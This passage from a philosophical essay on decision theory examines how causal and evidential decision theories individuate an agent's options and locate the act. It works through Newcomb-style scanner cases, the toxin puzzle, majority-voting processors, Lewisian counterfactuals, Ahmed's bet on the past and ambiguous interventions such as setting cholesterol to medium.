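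### Options that depend on the outside world

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues against the requirement that people with the same mental states have the same options. A thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt had already raised a difficulty for Hedden. In it, a demon watches someone's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision, so whether she can make it depends on the demon. Hedden answered that the demands of rationality don't apply to an agent obstructed in this way.

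Koon replies with the example of a gambler who can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from deciding on the woodchipper, but he never considers it and wastes his money on the lottery. He is surely open to criticism for not investing, even though the angel has removed one of his options. Hedden later limited the exemption to agents who can't make the decision that looks best to them. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who blocks only the investment, and points out that it would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

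A more general argument, which doesn't involve angels, starts from the fact that deciding takes time. For any agent, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by an unseen bus and will not finish making any decision. That person has no options, so if options depended only on mental states, no agent would have any.

Koon proposes that we build options from the smallest units that the agent consciously controls, usually single muscles or mental faculties. An option specifies what she does with every one of these units over a short interval. This gives a single list of mutually exclusive options, and the limits of her control determine how finely they are divided. If she can't choose to move her hand six micrometres instead of seven, these are not separate options. The drawback is that the list is enormous, since setting off for Damascus left foot first is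 a different option from setting off right foot first. Koon thinks that any detailed account will have this consequence, because each way of moving could correspond to a different decision.

Koon's argument shows that what an agent can do depends partly on her surroundings. It doesn't establish that acts take place outside the mind, though the paper's title might suggest this. Someone could accept the argument and still hold that an agent's act is, in the first instance, a decision. Koon also counts what an agent does with her mental faculties, as well as her muscles, among her options.

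### Motor commands and control states

Schwarz thinks that neither overt acts nor decisions, as people usually describe them, can serve as options. He is nearly certain that he can raise his arms, but there is a tiny chance that he is paralysed or is a brain in a vat. If "I raise my arms" were an option, its expected utility would leave out those possibilities. Someone who dreads being a brain in a vat would then seem, absurdly, to have a reason to raise her arms.

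Decisions avoid that problem only if the agent can be certain of what she has decided, and skilled action poses another difficulty. In an example Schwarz borrows from Jeffrey, a marksman aims at a distant target and adjusts his hold on the rifle to the wind, choosing among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. "He decides to hit the target" fits too many of these settings, while "he decides to set his joints at exactly these angles" describes something he doesn't know he is doing.

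Jeffrey suggested that an option might be an assignment of probabilities. A robot that sends the signal for moving left might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz asks how the robot would work out these numbers and revise them when it learns that the floor is slippery. He proposes representing the signal itself. The things the robot assigns probabilities to would include a tag for each motor command, which doesn't describe the command or the movement. The robot learns from experience what usually happens after it chooses a given tag, and under what conditions something else happens.

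People are more complicated, but Schwarz treats them the same way. When someone chooses, her beliefs and desires produce a "control state", which causes a movement, a shift of attention or a new commitment. Her options are the tags for the control states available to her. Schwarz deals with Frankfurt's demon by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples.

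The proposal places the act in the agent's head but doesn't say exactly where. Schwarz notes that a hierarchy of control systems seems to be at work when people move their limbs, but decision theory assumes a single point where beliefs and desires lead to action. As an idealisation, he treats the hierarchy as a mechanism for selecting the final motor command. This is harmless for most purposes, but if something of value depends on a state in the middle of the hierarchy, a theorist has to say whether that state comes before the act or is part of it.

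### One act or many descriptions

Philosophers of action have long disagreed about how to count acts, which might seem to bear on this problem. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson imagined that he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He held that these are four descriptions of one act. Alvin Goldman argued in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that they are four acts, because each exemplifies a different property, though Davidson does some of them by doing others.

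CDT's verdicts are the same whether Davidson or Goldman is right about how to count acts. Schwarz describes someone who eats a berry from a bush without knowing whether it is a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. It is in fact a blueberry, and Schwarz follows Davidson's usage, so eating the berry and eating the blueberry are the same act. Suppose that a blueberry is worth 5, a tutsan berry is worth −50, leaving the bush alone is worth 0, and the agent is 70% sure that the berry is tutsan. "I eat a berry" then has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 50 = −33.5, while "I eat a blueberry" has an expected value of 5. Davidson would say that the two sentences describe one event and Goldman that they describe two acts, but both can agree that the sentences express different propositions, and CDT assigns expected utilities to propositions. On either view, the theorist must exclude "I eat a blueberry"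 from the agent's options because she isn't sure that the berry is a blueberry.

The dispute also doesn't settle where the act is located. Davidson's claim that the descriptions pick out only one event is compatible with that event being in the brain or in the arm, so someone who follows him still has to say which event it is. In "Agency" (1971), he said that all we ever do is move our bodies, but he stretched "movement" to include mental acts such as deciding.

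### A scanner between the command and the movement

A constructed example shows that CDT's recommendation can depend on where we locate the act. An agent faces Newcomb's two boxes, but there is no earlier prediction. Once she decides, her brain sends a motor command to her hand, and a scanner reads the command just before the hand moves. If the scanner reads a command to take only the opaque box, it instantly has $1,000,000 put in that box. Otherwise the box stays empty. The scanner is right 99% of the time, and her hand always obeys the command.

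If the act is the command, the contents of the box are one of its effects. Setting the command to "one box" gives the box a 0.99 probability of being full, so one-boxing is worth 990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" gives the box a 0.01 probability of being full, so two-boxing is worth 11,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, by the same arithmetic that EDT uses in the original problem.

If the act is the movement of the hand, the scanner has done its work by the time she acts. Let c be her credence that the command is for one box. The probability that the opaque box is full is then

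p = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.98c

and it stays the same when she supposes a different movement. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p, two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, and CDT recommends two-boxing whatever c is.

| Event treated as the act | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | CDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 990,000 | 11,000 | one-box |
| Motor command | 990,000 | 11,000 | one-box |
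| Movement of the hand | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | two-box |

The payoffs depend on the same physical events in every row, and her credences about those events don't change. CDT therefore fails the relocation test if the movement and the command are equally good candidates for the act.

Most of the theories of options above place the agent's option before the scan. Hedden would evaluate the decision and Schwarz the control state, and both come before the scanner reads anything. Lewis's definition probably has the same result, because it makes options the most specific propositions within the agent's control, and an agent who moves her hand at will also sends the motor command. Koon's account is harder to apply, because people don't consciously control motor commands as such. The agent should take both boxes if her option starts with her muscles, but only one if it starts with the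 exercise of a mental faculty.

Another reason to prefer the earlier events doesn't depend on any of these theories. If we change the movement but not the command, we suppose that the agent's brain sends the command to take two boxes while her hand takes one. Her hand would then be out of her control, much as in a spasm. A causal decision theorist might answer that this oddity is harmless, because interventions always separate an event from its usual causes. But the theorist wants to evaluate something the agent does, and a movement contrary to the agent's own command is a poor example of that.

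This argument also favours the decision over the command, since a command that nobody decided to send is odd too. It doesn't extend back to the beliefs and desires that lead to the decision. As Schwarz points out, people can't change their beliefs simply by an act of will, so a decision is the earliest thing under their control in the relevant way. If the scanner read the decision just before the command went out, the same argument would favour treating the decision as the act.

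The case for locating the act early is therefore fairly strong but not conclusive. Ordinary descriptions of Newcomb's problem suggest that acts are visible behaviour, and a theorist can hold that view without being wrong about any physical fact, including how nerves and muscles work.

### Spohn's argument for one-boxing

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) uses a case similar to the scanner to argue that causal decision theorists have been wrong about Newcomb's problem itself. The argument starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain-reading device, the "cerebroscope", will check her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks.

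Suppose that the illness is as bad as losing $1,000 and that the device is perfectly reliable. If the act is drinking, then by noon she has already won or lost the money, so not drinking is better by $1,000. If the act is the decision she makes tonight, and she will carry it out, then deciding to drink is worth $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000 and deciding not to drink is worth $0.

Spohn complains that decision theorists fail to distinguish decisions from actions. He gives them separate nodes in his causal graphs. In the toxin puzzle, arrows run from the decision to both the drinking and the cerebroscope's reading, so the decision is their common cause. To apply the usual rule for choosing an action, he removes the decision node and adds an arrow from the action to the decision's other effects. Here the new arrow runs from the drinking at noon tomorrow back to the reading at midnight tonight. Spohn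 says it records only that the two events share a cause, not backward causation. With the arrow in place, CDT recommends drinking.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and her taking one box or two, she should decide to one-box. Her decision can cause the prediction only if she made the decision first, perhaps before she had heard of the boxes. He suggests that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as someone can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

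In Ellery Eells's earlier version of the graph, some prior factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision doesn't influence the prediction. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn agrees that two-boxing is right in Eells's case. He also sees no reason to abstain from smoking in cases like the smoking lesion, but he imagines a variant in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. In that variant, a rational person wouldn't have the desire and so wouldn't smoke.

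Most of the disagreement between Eells and Spohn is therefore about a question of fact, whether someone made up her mind before the prediction. Probably not many people have settled on one-boxing before they learn about the problem. Such a decision also might not last, because an agent who can reconsider when she is standing in front of the glass will see that drinking now gains her nothing. Spohn replies that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. But if Bratman is right about which decisions people can make, someone who expects to change her mind tomorrow can't decide tonight to drink, so the valuable option isn't available to her.

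Even if we grant that she decided early and firmly, we still have to locate the act. An orthodox causal decision theorist could accept Spohn's graph with the decision node in it, evaluate the taking of the boxes as a separate event, and still recommend two-boxing, because that event has no effect on the prediction. Spohn recommends one-boxing because he counts the effects of the decision when he evaluates the action. So in at least one version of Newcomb's problem, CDT's verdict depends on whether the act is the decision or what follows from it. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

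### Three processors and a fourth

In the scanner example, the candidates for the act follow one another in time, but candidates can also exist at the same time. In another constructed example, three processors run the same program, and each sends a signal for option A, worth 10, or option B, worth 5. A circuit takes a majority vote and moves a robot arm accordingly. The processors work in step and always agree.

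Suppose that the act is the output of a single processor. The other two agree with each other, so they outvote it whatever it does. If q is the credence that they both output A, then each option is worth 10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 5q, so CDT treats A and B as equally good. If the act is instead the output of all three processors together, or the result of the vote, A is worth 10 and B is worth 5. Now suppose each processor uses 0.1 worth of electricity to output A and none to output B. If the act is a single processor's output, B is now better by 0.1. If the program reasons in this way, all three processors output B and the arm earns 5 instead of the available 9.7.

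Few people would call the output of one processor the robot's act, just as few would call the firing of one nerve cell a person's act. The processors contribute to a choice that the vote completes. A causal decision theorist can set the result of the vote without knowing whether the processors run the same program, or any program at all. Relabelling their signals also makes no difference, as long as the same voltages move the arm in the same way.

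Now suppose there is a fourth processor in another building. It runs in step with the other three but has no vote, and it controls its own arm. That arm breaks something worth 8 if it makes movement A and does no harm if it makes movement B. Let r be the credence that the fourth processor outputs A.

| What the agent sets | Value of A | Value of B | CDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote, or the three processors that feed it | 10 − 8r | 5 − 8r | A |
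| All four processors | 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 | B |

The verdict depends on whether the fourth processor is part of the act, so the causal decision theorist needs a reason to exclude it. She can't exclude it just because the vote doesn't affect it. The three voting processors don't affect one another either, and if the act included all four outputs, the breakage would be one of its effects. If she grouped the first three because they run the same program, she should include the fourth as well, and her theory will then recommend much the same actions as FDT.

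A better ground is that the three processors jointly control one arm and the fourth doesn't. An engineer could check this from the wiring, without interpreting any signal as a computation. It also matches how we treat people. The nerve cells that together move someone's hand belong to her act because of what they jointly bring about, while her twin's nerve cells don't, even if they always fire at the same moments. A supporter of FDT could object that we should give up our ordinary views about where an agent ends. But this ground doesn't appeal to the verdict, and it applies in the same way to robots and people.

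It can also have borderline cases. Suppose that the fourth processor is a spare, which joins the vote if one of the others breaks down and drives its own arm in the meantime. Whether it belongs with the three is unclear, and the verdict may depend on the answer. A theorist who locates the act at the vote has no such trouble, since the vote doesn't move the distant arm. (Uncertainty about which of the processors one is would be a separate problem.)

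### Stages of a chain and arbitrary mappings

The relocation test does reveal something in CDT that the physical facts do not settle. In the scanner example, respectable views about what an action is lead to opposite recommendations, with almost a million dollars at stake. Premise 4 of the counter-charge is therefore true of CDT in at least some cases.

The choice is limited, though. A decision causes a command, and the command causes a movement. These three events happen at different times and have different effects, and someone who had never heard of computation could identify each of them. A critic can't invent further candidates to get the verdict she wants, as she could with unrestricted mappings. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent decides after the predictor has left, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing whichever of the three counts as the act.

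But the tests must be equally strict for both theories, so the fair comparison is with the twin whose high voltage can mean either "cooperate" or "defect". That case has two candidates, as the scanner example did, so CDT doesn't have the advantage of fewer candidates. CDT's verdict changes, however, because the command affects what is in the box and the movement doesn't. Relabelling the twin's voltages doesn't change the effects of anything that either reading describes, but under strict sameness it still changes FDT's verdict.

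CDT's problem is also easier than FDT's to remove by changing the physical setup. CDT's recommendation varies with which stage of the chain counts as the act only when something the agent cares about depends on one stage but not on a later one. If the scanner reads her brain before she decides, no stage can affect the box, so CDT recommends two-boxing whichever stage counts as the act. If the scanner reads nothing until her hand has moved, every stage affects the box, so CDT always recommends one-boxing. For FDT, changing the timing or wiring of the twin prisoner's dilemma would not settle what the twin's voltages mean.

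## Fixing what changes with the act in causal decision theory

Once a causal decision theorist has decided which event is the act, she still has to work out what would be different if the agent did something else. She can use the do operator for this only if she already has a causal graph. If several graphs fit the physical facts equally well but lead to different recommendations, CDT has a problem identifying what depends on the act as well as which event is the act.

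### Relabelling the twin's voltages

The twin whose high voltage can mean either "cooperate" or "defect" causes no trouble for CDT. Nothing the agent does affects the voltage in the other room, whatever we call it, so she holds fixed her credence q that he presses the round button. She defects because her expected payoff from defecting, 4q + 1, is always more than her expected payoff from cooperating, 3q.

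The result is the same if she describes the states of the world using the twin's labels. Under the reversed mapping, the twin outputs "cooperate" when his voltage is low and he presses the square button. She has credence 1 − q in that state, where she gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. She has credence q that he outputs "defect", in which case she gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Cooperating is then worth 0(1 − q) + 3q = 3q, and defecting is worth 1(1 − q) + 5q = 4q + 1, as before. CDT passes the relabelling test here without a rule for when two processes compute the same function. MacAskill's economic process doesn't affect the calculation either, because the agent can't cause growth by pressing a button.

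CDT passes because causal relations hold between events however we describe them, a principle Donald Davidson defended in "Causal Relations" (1967). If a power cut stopped the lift, and the power cut was the worst thing to happen to the landlord all year, then the worst thing to happen to the landlord all year stopped the lift. The second description explains less, but it refers to the same event, with the same effects. Likewise, calling a voltage "defect" doesn't change its causes or effects.

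### What the principle leaves open

The principle doesn't tell us which causal relation CDT should use. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes an agent who can press a button that will improve the world. If she doesn't press it, Mary will later press another button with the same result. Once one button has worked, the other does nothing. Suppose the improvement is worth 10 to the agent and pressing is itself worth −1 to her. If we value each option by what it causes, pressing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and not pressing is worth 0. If we instead value each option by how things would be if she took it, pressing is still worth 9 but not pressing is worth 10, because Mary would bring about the improvement. The second method is clearly right, and the usual formulas for CDT follow it, so the slogan that CDT ranks acts by their effects is slightly inaccurate.

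Facts, as opposed to events, raise another difficulty. Suppose that determinism is true, so that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time fix everything that ever happens. One proposition states the laws and the complete state of the world yesterday, and another states the laws and the complete state tomorrow. As Kment points out, these are true in exactly the same possible worlds, yet an agent's decision today may affect what the second describes and can't affect what the first describes. So whether a fact depends on her act can depend on how we state it. This is still unlike relabelling a voltage, because the two propositions are about different days and we don't need a mapping to tell which is about yesterday.

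The most serious limit is that the principle applies only to events that happen. If an agent takes both boxes, her taking one box never occurs, so it has no effects under any description. CDT therefore needs an account of what would have happened if she had taken one box.

### Lewis's small miracles

Many causal decision theorists rely on the account of counterfactuals in Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C is true in the possible worlds where A happened that are most similar to ours. Which counterfactuals are true then depends on what makes one world more similar to ours than another.

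In Lewis's main example, Richard Nixon never pressed the nuclear button, but the button worked and nobody could have stopped the missiles. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world with a nuclear war is very unlike ours, so a world in which the signal fizzled out might seem closer. To avoid this result, Lewis compares four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button, assuming that our world's laws of nature are deterministic.

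| World | Violations of our laws | Match with our history |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and war follows | one small | exact until just before he presses it |
| 2. Our laws hold throughout | none | never exact, even in the remote past |
| 3. As in 1, but the signal vanishes in the wire | two small | exact until just before he presses it, then only approximate |
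| 4. As in 3, but every trace of the press vanishes too | one small and one very large | exact before the press and again soon after it |

The counterfactual about war is true only if the first world is the closest, so Lewis ranks the considerations that decide closeness. The most important is avoiding large and widespread violations of law, followed by having as large a region of exact match as possible, and then avoiding small violations, which he calls small miracles. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Lewis chose this ranking to fit counterfactuals that we already accept, and he admits that much vagueness remains. Those counterfactuals are ordinary judgements about buttons and matches, which people make without having any view about Newcomb's problem.

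The miracle comes slightly before the act. Suppose a match was lying still, a foot from the striking surface. If it had been struck and history had stayed the same until that instant, the match would have had to travel a foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period, and he thinks there may be no definite fact about how it would have gone. He hopes there isn't, because a definite dependence of the immediate past on the present would look like backward causation.

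This indefiniteness can affect CDT if the agent cares about what happens during the transition. Suppose that having a switch down at noon is worth 10 to her and leaving it up is worth 0. An alarm, worth −20 to her, goes off if her hand crosses a beam on the way to the switch, but she could also reach around the beam. If the act is the switch's going down, it is worth −10 if her hand crosses the beam and 10 if she reaches around it, and there may be no fact about which would have occurred. The remedy is to start the act earlier, so that the options are the movements she could begin now. Reaching around the beam is then worth 10, and she should do it. The scanner example is similar, since the change that leads to a different hand movement could come before or after the scan.

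The length of the transition depends on what we suppose. If we suppose that someone is in a different city at noon, history may have to differ for hours beforehand to get her there. An agent's options are things she can do straight away, so a fraction of a second is usually enough. In Newcomb's problem the predictor left long before the transition starts, and CDT recommends two-boxing however the transition goes.

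### Counterfactuals that run backwards

Lewis also recognises a different way of reading counterfactuals. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. The second argument reasons from a different present to a different past, which Lewis calls back-tracking. Each conclusion can be true in a suitable context.

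An agent in Newcomb's problem can likewise reason that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the box would be full. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that this reading of the conditional may be available when the predictor is very reliable, and credits the point to Terry Horgan. If we used this reading in CDT's formula, CDT would recommend one-boxing, with the same expected values as EDT.

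This is a large change in the verdict, but causal decision theorists have a good reason to reject the back-tracking reading. On Lewis's analysis of causation, an effect depends on its cause through counterfactuals read in the standard way. A theory that used the back-tracking reading would no longer track what the agent can bring about, so using the standard reading is part of what makes the theory causal. By contrast, FDT's definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't specify which code to use for the twin's voltages.

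Lewis's ranking may not deliver the standard reading, however. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that, in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, the ranking fails to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way around. If Elga is right, a causal decision theorist could use a simpler rule that Lewis considered first. This rule keeps history as it was until shortly before the act, makes the act happen with as little other change as possible, and then lets the actual laws take over. Lewis thought it too narrow for a general theory because it can't handle suppositions without a date ("if kangaroos had no tails") and rules out time travel, but neither limitation matters much to someone deciding whether to take a box.

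### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, devised a bet that poses a problem for small miracles. In the version Kment discusses, an agent is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws together guaranteed that she would keep it down.

| Option | Yesterday and the laws guaranteed that her arm would stay down | They did not |
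|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keep arm down | 1 | −10 |

Let p be her credence that her arm was guaranteed to stay down. If a different act would require only a small miracle today, yesterday would have been the same whatever she did, so CDT uses p for both options. Raising her arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. CDT recommends raising it, by a margin of 9, whatever p is.

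But the agent knows that if she raises her arm, nothing guaranteed that it would stay down, so she will lose 1. If she keeps it down, she will win 1. Ahmed concludes that she should keep it down, and Kment agrees. On their view, CDT goes wrong because it gives weight to a prize of 10 that she is certain she could never collect.

A causal decision theorist could respond by holding the laws fixed instead of the past. Cian Dorr, among others, has defended this reading of counterfactuals. On this reading, if the agent had raised her arm, the past would have been different, perhaps only microscopically, in a way that led her to raise it without a miracle. Raising her arm is worth −1 and keeping it down is worth 1, so CDT now recommends keeping it down.

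Kment replies with a second bet that has the same payoffs. It is about whether the state the world was actually in yesterday, together with the laws, whatever they are, guaranteed that her arm would stay down. If we hold the laws fixed, supposing a different act can no longer change the answer. The values are again 11p − 1 and 11p − 10, so CDT recommends raising her arm, and she will again lose 1. Kment proposes a hybrid, in which an agent should evaluate her options as EDT does to the extent that she thinks facts outside her influence determine what she does, and otherwise as CDT does.

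Ahmed's bet is good evidence for premise 4 of the counter-charge, because CDT's verdict depends on whether we hold the past or the laws fixed, even though the act, the payoffs and the agent's credences stay the same. It is hard to see what physical fact could settle which to hold fixed. But a theorist can't choose anew for each problem. She needs one general rule for counterfactuals, and she can argue for it on grounds unrelated to decisions, such as whether it makes the remote past depend on what people do today.

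In most decision problems, the choice of rule for what changes with the act makes no difference, because the change in the past can be too small to affect anything the agent cares about. Newcomb's problem is an exception if the laws guarantee that the predictor is right. Holding the laws fixed would then make the prediction match whichever act the agent took, so one-boxing would be worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the laws allow mistakes, and a microscopic change in the past needn't affect the prediction.

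In the twin prisoner's dilemma, CDT probably recommends defection on either rule, even if both brains are deterministic. The laws don't guarantee that the two brains started out alike, so a small difference in the agent's own past is enough for her to act differently, and the twin's voltage stays the same.

### Setting cholesterol to medium

An option can also leave out details that affect its outcome. Spirtes and Scheines give a simplified example of this from medical research in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In it, blood contains two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. Each can be low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

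| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

Researchers who know only about total cholesterol might ask what would happen to someone's risk if they set her total to medium. Her risk is 10% if they do this by raising HDL and lowering LDL, but 80% if they do it by lowering HDL and raising LDL. The risk in the whole population is about 48% in the example, so setting her total to medium could help her a great deal or seriously harm her. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

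Data about people whose total is already medium don't resolve the ambiguity. About 61% of them have heart disease, because the harmful combination is more common among them than the protective one, but a new drug might produce the two combinations in different proportions. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would give a single figure that depended on how the drug worked and wouldn't show that another drug might have the opposite result. Spirtes and Scheines think that, without further information, the best answer is to report both risks. A researcher could also assign probabilities to the underlying combinations or say that she can't tell.

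Even if the researchers knew every number in the table and every causal arrow, they couldn't say what setting the total to medium would do, because the question has no single answer. But the ambiguity matters only for some effects. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 30% whichever way the total is made medium. Setting the total to medium then has a determinate effect on heart disease, though not on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

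### A punctual bus and a late one

"Take the bus" can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that walking to work is worth 6 to an agent, and that two buses leave from different stops. The punctual bus is worth 10 and the late one is worth 0. If m is the probability that she would catch the punctual one, taking the bus is worth 10m, and CDT recommends it only if m is above 0.6. When she took a bus in the past, she caught the punctual one eight times out of ten, which would make taking the bus worth 8. If we instead treat the two stops as equally likely, it is worth 5 and she should walk. Setting the Act node to "bus" doesn't determine which value of m to use.

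If she knows which stop is which, she should list the two trips separately, as with the 8:05 and 8:20 buses, and take the punctual one. If she can't tell the stops apart, m measures her uncertainty about which bus she would catch, and CDT can average over it as it does over any other uncertainty.

An agent can never control every detail of how she acts. She can't choose the exact force with which she spins a roulette wheel, and there may be no fact about where the ball would have landed if she had spun it. Kment notes that the simplest counterfactual version of CDT fails when no single outcome would have resulted from an option. The versions that Lewis and James Joyce developed avoid this problem because they don't require a unique outcome, so the agent can use the chance of each result instead.

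More physical detail doesn't help with the twin. Even if we described every electron in his brain, his high voltage would still fit both "cooperate" and "defect". "Take the bus", by contrast, is ambiguous because it leaves out physical facts, and an agent who can choose her bus can supply them.

### Choosing variables and defining interventions

Statisticians and philosophers of science face a general version of this problem, because the causal relations a researcher finds can depend on the variables she uses. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* points out that people can set a high-level variable such as total cholesterol only through lower-level variables they can control.

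One response is to allow only variables with well-defined interventions to serve as causes. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice (2022)* lists the philosopher James Woodward as a supporter of this constraint. The paper proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify that effect. This fits both versions of the cholesterol example, since total cholesterol is a poor choice of cause when LDL and HDL affect the risk differently but a harmless one when only the total matters.

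A causal decision theorist can apply the same constraint to options. "Take the bus" is acceptable if every way of doing it is worth the same to the agent. Otherwise, the theorist should divide it into more specific options. This reason for preferring one list of options to another comes from medicine and statistics and doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem, so it meets the condition that a theorist must justify her choice without appealing to the verdict.

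The constraint, however, relies on the idea of an intervention, which some people find suspicious. On Woodward's approach, roughly, one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. But an intervention must itself cause the first variable to change, and must not influence the second by any other route. In a 2026 online debate about FDT, one participant complained that Pearl's definitions are circular in much the same way, and that nobody has said what an intervention fundamentally is.

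The complaint would be damaging if Pearl or Woodward wanted to define causation in noncausal terms, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about what causes what. We can't easily define "earlier" without using words for time, but there is still a fact about whether the predictor left before the agent chose. Researchers can also check many causal claims by experiment, and *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) develops a theory of what causation is that is meant to explain why their methods succeed. Even if every such theory fails, FDT gains no advantage over causal decision theory, because both rely on the do operator.

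### Does causal decision theory suppose the impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares make the more ambitious claim that CDT, like FDT, requires the agent to suppose something impossible. In CDT, she supposes that she acts differently while her decision function behaves as before. If that function outputs "two boxes" and she does whatever it outputs, she can't take one box.

Schwarz rejects this description of CDT. He argues that when we consider what would happen if the agent took one box, we also imagine that her decision function outputs one-boxing. He is sure that the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't require impossible suppositions, and he thinks Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

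He is right about Lewis. In the closest world, a few extra neurons fire, the agent decides to take one box, and she takes it. This breaks one of our laws of nature but involves no contradiction. It is less clear whether he is right about Pearl's version. Suppose the graph has a node for the output of the agent's decision function and a later node for the movement of her hand. Setting the later node leaves the earlier one unchanged, so the theorist does imagine the mismatch that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But this mismatch is possible, because it is only a kind of spasm, as in the scanner example. The theorist can also avoid it by treating the decision as the act.

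The accusation that causal decision theory also supposes something impossible looks stronger if the agent is a computer program that has proved it will take two boxes. "I take one box" is then inconsistent with mathematics together with the belief that the machine is running the program correctly. But a causal decision theorist can suspend that belief when supposing the act, and imagine that a circuit misfires. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the belief and suppose that the mathematics is different. Schwarz wonders why they do, since the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. If FDT can be revised in that way, neither theory has to suppose anything impossible.

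Another participant in the 2026 debate made the more modest complaint that, even if Lewis considers only possible worlds, there may be no fact about which of them is closest. That may be true in Ahmed's bet, but none of the rules considered so far makes the twin's voltage depend on what we call it.

### Physics as mathematics

Demski's argument about CDT, in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, was that "physics is math". He appealed to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure. A causal decision theorist should still be able to make decisions if that hypothesis is true. But every fact about what happens, including what the agent does, would then be a mathematical fact. Supposing that she acted differently would mean supposing that some mathematical truth was false, just as in FDT.

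Another commenter replied that physicists can often describe the world as a dynamical system, which is a set of states and a rule for getting from each state to the next. The rule determines what would follow if we suddenly changed the state, so this counterfactual is well defined even though the change itself violates physical law. The commenter conceded that the violation has consequences.

A toy system shows how this works. Its state is a single digit, and each step doubles that digit and keeps the last digit of the result. Starting from 1, it runs through 1, 2, 4, 8, 6. If we change the third state to 5, we get 1, 2, 5, 0, 0. The system breaks its rule once, between the second and third states. Twice two is still four, and we use the same arithmetic to work out the later states.

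The method needs an exact state to start from. If we suppose only that the third state was odd, the next state could be 2, 6, 0, 4 or 8, depending on which odd number we choose. An agent's options are also coarse descriptions of physical states, so the ambiguity of "take the bus" can arise here. That ambiguity doesn't come from mathematics, and describing the option more exactly removes it.

Demski accepted the reply and said that he no longer endorsed his argument, because it takes more than "physics is math" to show that CDT has to deal with logical counterfactuals. The toy system supports this. Suppose a second system starts from 1 and follows the same rule, with no connection to the first. When we change the first system's third state to 5, the second still runs through 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, and the agent needs to know nothing else about it to apply CDT. Under FDT, she would suppose that the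 rule itself gives 5 when applied to 2, so that both systems change together. She would then have to decide which other systems follow the same rule, and she can't tell that from the digits they display until she knows how to read them.

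## Choosing the act proposition and its correlates in evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory needs no causal graph and no rule for counterfactuals. An agent who follows it never asks what would have happened if she had acted differently, so it doesn't matter to her whether counterfactuals hold the past or the laws fixed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts avoiding causal notions as an advantage, because many philosophers find causal influence unclear, while probabilistic independence has a short definition. Bertrand Russell even wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. A is independent of B if the agent's credence in A is the same as her credence in A given B.

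To use that definition, the agent must already have a proposition for each act and credences conditional on it. The counter-charge applies to EDT if the physical facts don't determine these propositions and credences, and her decision depends on which ones she uses.

### Jeffrey's framework

Jeffrey presented his version of EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey made propositions the objects of both belief and desire. An agent can be more or less confident that it will rain, and can want it to rain more or less strongly. Acts are also propositions, and differ from propositions about the weather only in that the agent can make them true. She assesses them almost as an observer would.

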